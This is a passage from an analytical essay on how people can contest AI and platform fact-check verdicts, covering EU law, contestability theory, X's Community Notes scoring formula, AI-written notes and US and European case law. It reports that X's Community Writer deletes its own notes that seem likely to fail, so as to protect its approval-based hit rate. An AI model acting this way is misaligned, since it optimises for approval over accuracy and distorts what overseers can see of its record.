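In February 2025 the same court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

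This ruling could help someone whose account loses income because software scored them as a repeat source of misinformation. It would do little for Caron, since a verdict about a photograph depends mostly on the photograph and hardly at all on his personal data. An explanation of how the verdict was reached may also not show that it was wrong.

### What a speaker must be told

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. Platforms under the DSA have to consider any complaint, so the first standard is easy to meet there, and most of the argument will be over what should overturn a verdict.

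Freiesleben and colleagues focus on that second question. Their examples are bank loans and students accused of cheating, but a fact-check fits the same scheme. Let y be 1 if a claim is false and 0 if it is true. The system uses evidence x to estimate the probability p that the claim is false, and publishes "false" if p is above a threshold, say 0.9. The verdict is normatively correct if it matches y. It is epistemically correct if the evidence supports it, meaning that the true probability given x falls on the same side of the threshold as p. A verdict can be correct in one sense but not the other. For example, West Point's answers supported the conclusion that Pete Hegseth had never applied, until he produced his letter.

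From this they build four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for changing a verdict first:

- Normative contestability: the verdict is wrong about the facts.
- Epistemic contestability: the verdict is not the one the evidence supports.
- "Somewhere contestability": the system gives an unsupported verdict in some very similar case.
- "Somewhere inaccuracy": the system's probability is off in some very similar case, even if its verdict there is right.

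Common methods of explaining a model reach only the bottom two. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. LIME estimates which features pushed the probability up or down, and Anchors finds features that are enough to determine the result. Any of these may reveal something absurd, such as that asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is right, shows only that the model errs somewhere near the case. Nearly every model does, so the bank can admit the error and still refuse the loan.

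They find three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers could usually have trained many models that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. Suppose six of ten such models label a claim false and four label it true. Whichever answer the evidence supports, at least four are wrong, so a company that picked one of the ten at random had at least a 40% chance of picking one that misjudges the claim. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models in the smaller group. Agreement proves much less, because all ten could share a mistake.

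Incorrect inputs are another ground for appeal. If the bank recorded the wrong salary and the model would have approved the loan with the right one, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The last ground is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts the system never considered, such as a student's dated drafts of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence does not increase an ideal predictor's average number of mistakes. Real models are not ideal, and the proof has little bearing on speakers who lie. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes both sides want the right answer.

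Huang and Grote instead assume a conflict. A company may prefer not to have its errors found, and since many counterfactuals are true of any decision, it can choose one that doesn't reveal an error. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help them choose the right ones. For simple clerical errors, they recommend the simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is correct.

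### Contesting Grok's answer about a photograph

Grok claimed that Caron's picture of a girl in Gaza came from Yemen in 2018. Suppose xAI had offered the counterfactual explanation that Grok would have answered "Gaza" if a well-known Gaza building had been visible behind the girl. Caron might conclude that Grok gives too much weight to scenery. But a picture without that building could still come from Yemen, so the explanation would not refute the verdict.

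If xAI had run several equally accurate versions of Grok and they had split between Gaza and Yemen, Caron would have had good grounds for a review, though the split would not show where the photo was taken. Unlike a bank, which must approve or refuse, a fact-checker can publish "unverified". If a large minority of equally accurate models disagreed with the rest, that seems reason enough to do so before accusing anyone. Comparing Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would be a rougher test. They were built by different companies and are not equally accurate, so the 40% calculation would not apply, but a disagreement would still be worth investigating.

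Caron would have had a better case if Grok had relied on an incorrect input, such as a 2018 web page showing a different child, because he could have put the two pictures side by side. The label on Evan Vucci's photograph of Trump was an error of this kind, since Meta's software had recorded the genuine picture as a copy of the fake. Caron would have been helped most by the photographer's original file with its date and location, which is overruling evidence and bears directly on whether the claim is true.

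To use any of this, Caron needed the details that a proper request for comment would have given him, and to know whether Grok gave other answers to the same question. He also needed somewhere to send his evidence and somebody with the power to act on it. He did not need to know how a neural network works. If Article 17 had applied, it would have given him the facts relied on, but it does not mention disagreement between models. Somebody less prominent than a member of parliament might need help. The DSA lets people authorise an organisation to complain for them, which could provide something like Huang and Grote's case worker.

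### Harm that comes before the appeal

An appeal can restore a post's reach, but by then many people have seen the label and moved on. Users accused Caron of spreading disinformation while the story was still in the news, whereas a dispute body has 90 days to decide. HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, tested the DSA's procedures by reporting illegal content. Arimont cites its finding that proceedings often went more than 90 or even 180 days without a decision. Articles 17, 20 and 21 do not suspend a restriction while a complaint is pending. A platform that reverses its decision must tell the complainant, but it does not have to tell the people who saw the label.

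Defenders of deciding first can answer that waiting also does harm. A false post about a medicine can hurt people while the fact-checker waits for its author to reply, and those people don't get a hearing either. This is a good argument for labelling the post at once, but a much weaker one for immediately adding a strike to the account or stopping its owner's income, because readers gain little from applying those penalties before the complaint is resolved. A platform could delay the penalties, mark the label as disputed while the complaint is pending, and notify the accounts that saw the label if the complaint succeeds.

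The DSA itself sometimes requires a warning or a chance to respond before a decision. A regulator must give a dispute body an opportunity to react before withdrawing its certificate. It must do the same before withdrawing the status of a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle with priority. A platform must also warn users before suspending them for frequently posting obviously illegal content.

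Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* (2024), known as the European Media Freedom Act, gives news organisations a chance to reply before a platform acts. A very large platform that wants to hide or demote a recognised media provider's content for breaching its terms must first send its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The rule has exceptions, including one for action platforms take under their DSA duties to reduce risks to society, and platforms may well treat disinformation as such a risk. Where the rule applies, a newspaper can defend a photograph before Facebook demotes it, but a bystander who took and posted the same photograph has to appeal afterwards.

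## The view that raters who disagree should decide

A chance to comment and an appeal both leave the verdict with one decision-maker, usually a fact-checker or the platform. People who distrust that decision-maker gain little from either. In Community Notes, volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other decide instead.

Suppose a note claims that a conservative senator has posted a misleading figure. Liberal raters may like any note that criticises her, so their approval is weak evidence that the note is good. The note also needs support from people who usually side with her, and they have good reason to look for mistakes in it. They do part of what her press office would do if a fact-checker rang. Nobody has to contact the senator or wait for her reply, and a user with few followers and no press office gets the same protection.

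People seem willing to accept corrections of politicians they support. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's creators recall showing early mock-ups to people across the political spectrum, who said they generally liked the person posting but appreciated learning that the post might be wrong. Published notes also tend to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. X also publishes its scoring code and ratings, so an outsider can check how a note came to appear, which nobody can do for Grok's answers.

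But raters who share the senator's politics don't know what she knows. If a note had said that Pete Hegseth never applied to West Point and cited the academy's press office, his supporters might well have accepted it, since the best available source backed it up and only Hegseth had the letter. Bridging protects speakers from partisan raters, but it does much less for a speaker whose evidence nobody else has seen.

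### How the bridging algorithm works

The software uses people's past ratings of notes to work out who usually disagrees, without any data on their politics. Meta's *Keeping people better informed* illustrates this with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos helpful, and Maria rates all five unhelpful. If all three later rate a new note helpful, Maria's rating counts for more because, judging by her past ratings, she was likely to rate it unhelpful.

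Meta built its system on X's published code. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives X's core formula, which predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general average across all ratings
- iᵤ, the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who likes most notes
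- iₙ, the note's helpfulness
- fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, whose product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides

The software has to estimate all of these from the ratings. It looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible, and X repeats the calculation every hour:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

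The first part measures how far off the predictions are. The rest penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. So if a note's quality or its politics could explain its popularity, the software tends to attribute the popularity to politics.

X displays a note only if its helpfulness, iₙ, is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score, fₙ, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) puts the cut-off for an unhelpful note at −0.08, and notes between the two helpfulness cut-offs need more ratings. Only helpfulness counts in a note's favour, so support that comes from a shared viewpoint does not help it.

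Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes on the senator's post. Her opponents have a viewpoint score of +1 and her supporters have −1. All raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2. Suppose also that these values are known, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who rate it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Supporters who rate it helpful | 2 of 20 (10%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
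| All raters who rate it helpful | 78% | 70% |
| Helpfulness before the penalty | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness after the penalty | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Passes the 0.40 threshold | No | Yes |

For note A, the best fit before penalties must satisfy 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95 for the opponents and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.10 for the supporters. Adding the equations gives a helpfulness of 0.325, and subtracting them gives a viewpoint score of 0.425. The same steps give note B a helpfulness of 0.50 and a viewpoint score of 0.02. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the effect of about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness, so note B's helpfulness falls to 0.50 × 100/109, or 0.46, and note A's to about 0.29. Note A would have won a simple vote, but X would not display it.

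Even if thousands more of the senator's opponents rated note A helpful, its helpfulness would stay below 0.35, because the software would attribute their support to their viewpoint. Her supporters have roughly as much influence here as her opponents, although the opponents outnumber them four to one.

They don't have a veto, though. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a note needs sufficiently high predicted ratings from both camps, but it can get them with well under half of one camp in favor. Suppose 50 opponents and 50 supporters rate another note, and every opponent likes it. With the values used here, the note reaches 0.40 if just 14 supporters like it too. Unless one of X's other checks stopped it, it would appear even though 36 of the senator's 50 supporters were against it.

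Because of the penalty, a good note can also fail for lack of ratings. With the same pattern of approval but only 20 ratings, note B would score about 0.35, and it would need 36 ratings to pass. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only on helpfulness and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. Readers can therefore infer very little about a post from the absence of a note.

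Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published. The rule compares support and opposition separately for each camp, so it keeps the idea of bridging. In a replay of X's data, it added 35,945 notes. Publishing these extra notes would correct more false posts but also give more authors a reason to object.

### What the author of a post can do

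Meta notifies authors when it publishes a note on their post. They can't remove the note, but they can fill in a form to request an additional review. Under Meta's rules, different contributors then get a chance to review the note, which stays up in the meantime and comes down if they agree it is unhelpful. As recently as March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board found that users had no way to appeal a note, and Meta said it was considering adding a way to request a review.

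X's help page doesn't explain what happens after an author asks for a review. Metricool, a marketing software company, says in its guide *What are Community Notes on Twitter?* that X brings in more contributors, and that the note disappears only if it no longer counts as helpful. Neither X's help page nor Meta's rules give the number of authors who ask for a review or the number of notes that are removed, so an author can't tell from them whether asking is worthwhile.

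If X treats the new ratings like the old ones, a review can change the result. Note B had a helpfulness of 0.46 after 100 ratings. If eleven more people from both camps all rated it unhelpful, its helpfulness would fall below 0.40.

Getting the author's evidence to those eleven people is harder. An additional review lets the author appeal but is hardly a hearing, because neither company describes a step in which the new raters must read the author's answer. Someone with the original of a disputed photograph can post it in the thread and hope that the raters look at it. The raters also judge whether the note is helpful, and a wrong note can seem helpful.

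A wrong note on Meta does less damage than a wrong fact-check, because it does not limit the post's reach or give the post's author a strike. When Meta's software finds identical or nearly identical posts, Meta now asks contributors whether the note belongs on those too, and adds it only if enough of them agree. A person comparing Evan Vucci's photograph of Trump with the altered version would at least have had a chance to notice the agents' faces. The lack of a proper hearing matters more on X, where a note can cost an author revenue.

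### Defences that only raters can see

Contributors to X's Community Notes must classify each post they write about as potentially misleading or not misleading. Wack and Warren wanted to know how many of the posts that people doubt are accurate, and what Community Notes does for the accurate ones. They took a 10% sample of replies that asked Grok questions such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. They removed deleted posts and also replies within conversations, which rarely receive notes. That left 29,294 posts, of which Grok called 19,042 either true (51.4%) or false.

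Grok can be wrong, and professional fact-checkers often disagree with it, but the rough balance between true and false claims seems fairly robust. The AI search service Perplexity independently judged 600 of the queried claims. Where it could reach a clear answer, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity's judgments are taken as correct, 50.2% of the queries were about true claims. The two models may share some mistakes. Some users were joking or mocking the poster, but excluding queries that looked insincere raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.

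Wack and Warren looked up the same posts in the public Community Notes data. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%, or 968 posts. The raters' decisions agreed somewhat with Grok's verdicts, as X displayed a critical note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true.

There were 171 notes in that 1.6%, on 152 posts, and not all of them were mistakes. In 57.3% of them, the writer said the post's central claim was false, so either the note or Grok had to be wrong. In another 37.4%, the writer objected only to something else, such as the framing or a minor detail. One began by granting that "the core story is true". The post's author might reasonably resent having that note displayed as a correction, but it would be hard to call the note false.

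The 2,981 notes defending posts, which X never displays, covered 1,557 of these posts. Wack and Warren traced the exclusion to the scoring code. The rules that promote notes to display skip every note that classifies a post as not misleading, although the rules that reject notes still apply to it. X's developer guide lets AI writers classify a post as "not_misleading", but their notes with that classification can't appear either.

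X stopped giving defences any status in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. It later let them have a status again, but not the "helpful" status they need to be displayed. It says it plans to allow that too. The ratings from 2022 don't support X's explanation very well. Raters said the post didn't need a note in 11.2% of their unhelpful ratings of defences, compared with 49.4% of their unhelpful ratings of critical notes. On the posts in the main sample, raters marked defences helpful more often than critical notes (60.6% compared with 50.0%).

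X has a better reason to be careful. Where Grok reached a clear verdict, contributors wrote 1,046 defences of posts it judged true and 1,037 of posts it judged false. Raters marked the defences of false posts helpful slightly more often (62.2% against 58.6%). These are raw shares, and the bridging formula might have kept many of those defences from being displayed, but displaying defences would probably still mean endorsing some false posts. Wack and Warren suggest testing the display of defences that meet the same standards as critical notes, which seems a sensible way to find out how many false posts would be endorsed.

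A defence can help a speaker only by persuading other raters to reject a critical note. If they accept the note, the public reads it without the defence, and if they reject it, the public sees nothing, just as if nobody had looked at the post. This is a serious gap in the claim that the speaker's side is represented, because her sympathisers can help block an accusation but can't publish an answer to it. If Grok has already told the thread that an accurate post is false, no note can appear to clear the post's author, no matter how many of the author's opponents would endorse one.

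### Notes that AI writes

Software now writes much of the criticism that raters judge. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed on X in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Contributors still decide which notes appear, so there is no single judge, but the company that runs the system is now also the main accuser. X says on its help page that notes "do not represent X's viewpoint" and that its teams cannot edit them. These assurances are less reassuring when the company's program drafts about half of the notes that appear.

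AI writers must qualify before contributors see their notes. X checks whether their 50 most recent attempts have working links, avoid abuse, and address the claim without adding opinion. Once an AI qualifies, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day and a 20% rate allows 500. The Community Writer also checks the ratings of its own notes every minute and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

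All this pushes AI writers towards notes that both camps like. Accuracy helps a note win approval, but X rewards the approval. The post's author has no part in the process. The Community Writer uses sources suggested by people who requested a note because they doubt the post. It can search X and may find the author's reply, but it doesn't request one. Messaging the author before submitting a draft would be easy enough to add, although waiting for an answer would delay the note.

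The AI's notes compare reasonably well with those people write. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, 1.12% of the AI's notes received unhelpful status, versus 4.13% of human notes. Fewer of the AI's notes reached helpful status too, but they had started later and so gathered fewer ratings.

When one of these notes is wrong, it isn't clear who should answer for it. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a bot that had published 1,143 notes since the start of September as Zesty Walnut Grackle, a pseudonym the platform assigned at random. X can trace the operator through the account's verified contact details, but the person whose post the bot criticised cannot. The rating form and the note's detail page identify the note as AI-generated but don't give the speaker anyone to contact.

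Even close observers can struggle to tell who runs the bots. In May 2026, Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues found that in June the company's own writer produced most of the AI notes on display. The Community Writer's published code lists the accounts it has used, but few people with a note on their post will think to look there.

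Meta assigns responsibility more clearly. It told the Oversight Board that contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a human must submit it and counts as its author. This gives Meta a person to hold responsible but doesn't help the speaker much, because Meta publishes notes without their authors' names.

In X's Collaborative Notes, Grok starts drafting a note when an experienced note writer flags a post, and contributors can object while it is still drafting. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May 2026 in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Revisions that took up a challenge to a factual claim gained about 0.085 more in helpfulness than other revisions, a large difference when the helpfulness threshold is 0.40. The estimate comes from only 285 revisions and doesn't prove that the challenges caused the gain, but it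 fits the idea that disputing a draft improves it. Grok took up 37.7% of suggestions that criticised its sources and only 1.2% of those that expressed moral or personal judgments.

The post's author has no special right to suggest changes, but Grok reads the comments under a post when it writes its draft, so it might see a quick reply there. Few collaborative notes appear, since only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of other AI notes. A shortage of raters partly explains this, as half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer.

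### The Oversight Board's objections

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published an opinion on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta had given it little data, so it relied mainly on research about X and did not judge how well Meta's system works in general. It saw advantages in notes because they add context without removing speech. Its most serious objection concerns minorities. An algorithm that models disagreement along a single line can bridge only that division. If two large groups disagree about politics but share a prejudice against a third, that prejudice can lead them to agree.

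Suppose 100 people rate a hostile note on a post by a member of a small minority. Ninety-five of them belong to the two large camps, in roughly equal numbers, and 72 of those 95 find the note helpful. The other five belong to the minority and fit neither camp, and all five reject the note. With the same values as before, the formula gives the note a helpfulness of 0.48, so it passes easily. Unanimous opposition from the speaker's own group hardly matters, because the software has no way to identify that group as a side.

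*Two Fault Lines* explains that X uses only one dimension "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real divisions). X expects to add more as its data grow. In the meantime, its incentives discourage raters from dissenting. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that contributors gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when they don't, and that newcomers need enough standing before they can write notes. The five dissenters would therefore lose standing.

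The software may also find a division among contributors other than the one that matters. An expert told the board that contributors in a country divided between liberals and conservatives might split over a football star instead. The software would then count agreement between that player's fans and critics as bridging, even if all of them had the same politics.

The board was also concerned about coordinated rating. It cites research in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted. Eleven ratings would be enough to remove note B, and a published note's status stays open for two weeks. People protecting a false post could therefore remove an accurate note, and honest opponents of the post's author would have to find more raters to restore it. Meta told the board it had not detected any such manipulation, but the board doubted that the safeguards would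 be enough, especially as AI makes it easier to run many accounts.

Notes also tend to arrive late. The average delay on X was 26 hours in one study cited by the board. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport attack in England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

The board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries in crisis or conflict and, at least at first, out of countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks. It wanted Meta to report its criteria, and how it had applied them to each country, every six months during the initial expansion. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, lists the recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta agreed to consider the board's criteria fully and keep the board informed, and said it already tracks many of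 the same factors. It did not commit to reporting every six months or to excluding any particular country.

In the Latin American countries where Meta is testing notes, people can sign up as contributors, but Meta says it will publish notes and move away from fact-checking only once it is confident that the system works. The board recommended testing first. However, one of the countries is Nicaragua, whose government has imprisoned critics and driven journalists into exile. The board wanted Meta to prove that it could protect contributors' privacy before launching in countries like that.

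If Meta makes the change, someone in Mexico who posts a disputed photograph will no longer risk a strike or a loss of reach. But they will lose the right to send their evidence to a fact-checker who can withdraw the rating, and will have to ask for more ratings instead.

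## The view that no hearing is owed

People who hold this view object to making a hearing mandatory, and rarely to listening itself. They can agree that ProPublica was right to call Pete Hegseth and still oppose a rule requiring the call. They argue that issuing a verdict is speech, and that people who think the verdict wrong can say so in their own posts, articles and advertisements. R Street's argument that competing AI tools will correct one another also supports this view. Someone whose reputation is damaged badly enough by a false verdict can sue for defamation.

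### A verdict as the publisher's own speech

In September 1972 the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida House of Representatives. Tornillo wrote replies and demanded that the paper print them. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free of charge, as conspicuously as the attack and in the same kind of type, as long as the reply took up no more space than the attack. Refusing was a crime, but the *Herald* refused, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down.

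Chief Justice Warren Burger gave two reasons. First, printing a reply costs money and takes space from other material, so an editor who knows that criticising a candidate will trigger a reply may decide not to criticise. A law meant to add to political debate could therefore reduce it. Second, even if replies cost nothing, choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job, and the government may not take over part of it. Burger described at length the argument that a few owners controlled the press and that ordinary people could no longer answer it. He thought a responsible press desirable, but wrote that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated".

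Five years earlier the same court had upheld a very similar rule for radio in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), which Burger's opinion in *Tornillo* does not mention. A Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company had aired a talk by the preacher Billy James Hargis, who attacked the journalist Fred Cook as a dishonest reporter with Communist sympathies. Federal rules came to require a station that broadcast a personal attack to notify the target within a week, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer time to respond. The court reasoned that because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to use them, the government had to choose who got a licence and could require those it chose to share.

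A chatbot or a platform resembles the *Herald* more than the radio station. The Supreme Court refused in 1997 to extend the scarcity argument to the internet, and American regulators have since dropped the personal attack rule even for broadcasters. Burger's point about cost is weaker online, where a link to a reply takes almost no room. But a company that had to attach replies to its chatbot's answers might well program the chatbot to avoid naming people, the kind of silence Burger worried about.

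His other reason applies only if the AI's output counts as the company's expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority left open the case of a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company that hands its decisions to an AI is still expressing anything. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) therefore goes too far when it reads the decision as protecting a platform's choices about what to display, whether people or algorithms make them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. A Meta label is easier to treat as the company's expression, because people at Meta chose both the policy and the wording.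 Grok's answer to a user about a photograph is harder to describe as anybody's editorial judgment.

Even where *Tornillo* applies, it protects publishers from having to print something. Letting a speaker comment or appeal doesn't require that, though an appeal may burden a platform in another way. In 2022 one federal appeals court found that a Florida law requiring platforms to explain every removal thoroughly was probably unconstitutional, because platforms remove so many posts. Another upheld Texas's rules on explanations and appeals, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice William Brennan also wrote separately in *Tornillo* that the decision left open laws that let people who prove a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. These constitutional limits apply only to American governments. European legislatures have long required published replies,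 and Meta or xAI could offer a hearing voluntarily.

### What a duty to warn would do

In March 2008 the *News of the World*, a British Sunday newspaper, published a story and secretly filmed video of Max Mosley, then head of Formula One's governing body, with five women at what the paper called a Nazi orgy. The paper had not contacted him beforehand. By the time he reached a court, so many people had seen the video that the judge thought an injunction would be pointless. Mosley later won £60,000 for invasion of privacy, and the judge found no Nazi theme, but damages could not make people forget the pictures. Mosley told the European Court of Human Rights that the United Kingdom should have required the newspaper to warn him, so that he could have asked a judge to block publication.

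The court harshly criticized the newspaper but ruled unanimously against Mosley in *Mosley v. United Kingdom* (2011). It reasoned that any duty to warn people before publishing stories about them would need an exception for stories in the public interest, and an editor who reasonably believed the exception applied could skip the warning. Small fines would not make other editors comply, since a newspaper might willingly pay one to publish a scandal. Fines large enough to work, or criminal penalties, would also frighten reporters investigating politicians. The judges were considering how a general rule would affect serious journalism, and Mosley's own case was a poor guide to that.

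Critics of a duty to hear speakers argue more generally that advance notice gives powerful people time to suppress a story. With AI verdicts, delay is the more common danger, and it is the main reason for deciding first and hearing appeals later.

However, Mosley wanted notice so that he could keep private facts secret, whereas a speaker whose post is being fact-checked has already published the claim and mostly wants to supply evidence for it. Prior injunctions are also much harder to get in English defamation cases, where judges normally refuse them if the publisher intends to prove the story true. A deadline can limit the delay, and both Ofcom and the fact-checkers' code let publication go ahead when the speaker stays silent. The court's reasoning about exceptions is harder to answer. A legal duty would have to exempt urgent verdicts, and the platform would decide which verdicts were urgent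 and would probably classify most of them that way.

### When both sides get equal room

Readers who see a verdict and a denial side by side may conclude that the matter is open even when it isn't, a problem journalists call false balance. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested this in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), using the discredited idea that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that medical experts disagreed. The perceived disagreement statistically accounted for the lower certainty, so readers seem to have taken the article's two sides as a sign that experts were divided.

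This is a good argument against giving every speaker a reply of equal length and prominence, which is roughly what Florida's law required. It is a weak argument against asking for comment, because an editor can give a bad answer one line. Printing the reply with a note on how strong the evidence is would be a compromise, but it may not be enough. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave readers the actual number of experts on each side of various questions. Readers who also saw one comment from each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts agreed from those on which they didn't.

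So it matters what is in the reply. "The senator denies this" gives readers a reason to doubt the verdict but no evidence against it. A link to the Associated Press's original photograph is evidence, and leaving it out would mislead readers far more than including it. The objection also assumes that the publisher already knows the evidence is one-sided. With vaccines and autism, decades of research justify that confidence. But before Hegseth found his letter, ProPublica had two statements from West Point and nothing on the other side, so the evidence must have looked one-sided then too.

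### Auditing the system

The most serious argument for this view comes from Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who wants platforms to be more accountable. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that lawyers wrongly picture a platform as a small legal system, with rules like statutes, moderators like judges and appeals for people who lose. But a platform makes millions of decisions a day, and its staff largely determine them in advance when they choose how to train a classifier, where to set its threshold and which languages to spend money on. Mistakes are unavoidable at that scale, so the company can only choose which kinds to make more often, and a person reviewing one appeal never sees that choice.

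Appeals are also a poor sample of mistakes, because they come from people who noticed the decision, understood the procedure and had time to use it. Douek wants regulators to look at the whole system instead. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth, keeping records of how decisions are made, and requiring platforms to publish moderation plans, so that outsiders can check whether the platforms follow them.

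Suppose a platform's software labels a million posts a month and 5% of the labels, or 50,000, are wrong. If 2% of the people affected appeal and all of them win, the platform corrects 1,000 labels and leaves 49,000 in place. An auditor who checks 2,000 labels chosen at random should find about 100 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. If 40 of those errors come from matching genuine pictures with altered copies, as happened to Evan Vucci's photograph of Trump, fixing the matching software could prevent around 20,000 wrong labels a month. The auditor can check posts that the software didn't label in the same way.

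Those numbers are strong evidence that appeals alone are not an adequate safeguard. But an audit works only if the auditor can tell which labels are wrong. She can see for herself that two photographs differ, but if a label rests on a mistaken official record, she will look up the record and mark the label correct, because the speaker has the evidence against it. An audit without speakers would therefore undercount the errors that a hearing is best at finding. One solution would be to contact the speakers behind the random sample, which in this example would mean sending 2,000 messages rather than a million.

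An audit also does nothing for the person whose label led to it. Someone who has lost a month's income to a false match wants the money back, and a lower error rate next year won't return it. Douek's argument concerns which safeguard regulators should rely on most, and doesn't imply that the person affected is owed nothing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms both to undergo an independent audit every year and to handle complaints.

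### Suing over a false verdict

If nobody owes the speaker a hearing, the courts are the last resort, and most people who receive a bad verdict cannot use them. A defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact that refers to the claimant and harms their reputation. The verdict "This photograph shows Yemen" refers to a photograph rather than to the speaker. Even a label on a named person's work may not qualify. In 2022, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the American television journalist John Stossel over fact-check labels on two of his videos, treating the labels as protected opinion.

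The suits that get further concern made-up claims about people in chatbot answers and search summaries. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks these suits in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, counted two of the more recent ones as only the eighth and ninth in American courts.

In American defamation law, a private claimant usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), failing to investigate is not by itself reckless, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A publisher who never asks a public figure for comment may therefore be safer than one who asks, receives convincing evidence and publishes anyway, which gives companies a reason, though not a good one, to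 avoid holding hearings.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, who hosts a radio programme about gun rights. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit in 2023 and received an answer that falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Riehl testified that he did not believe the answer at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. The court also cited OpenAI's warnings about errors and its efforts to reduce them. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters could not win by arguing that OpenAI released a product it knew would make mistakes, because that would have made the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

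The court treated Walters as a public figure on the subject of guns, partly because he could use his programme to answer false statements. Defenders of the no-hearing view advise people with a grievance to reply in much the same way, and here Walters's ability to do so made the legal remedy harder to get. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which under Georgia law ruled out punitive damages, and he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known what ChatGPT was going to tell Riehl.

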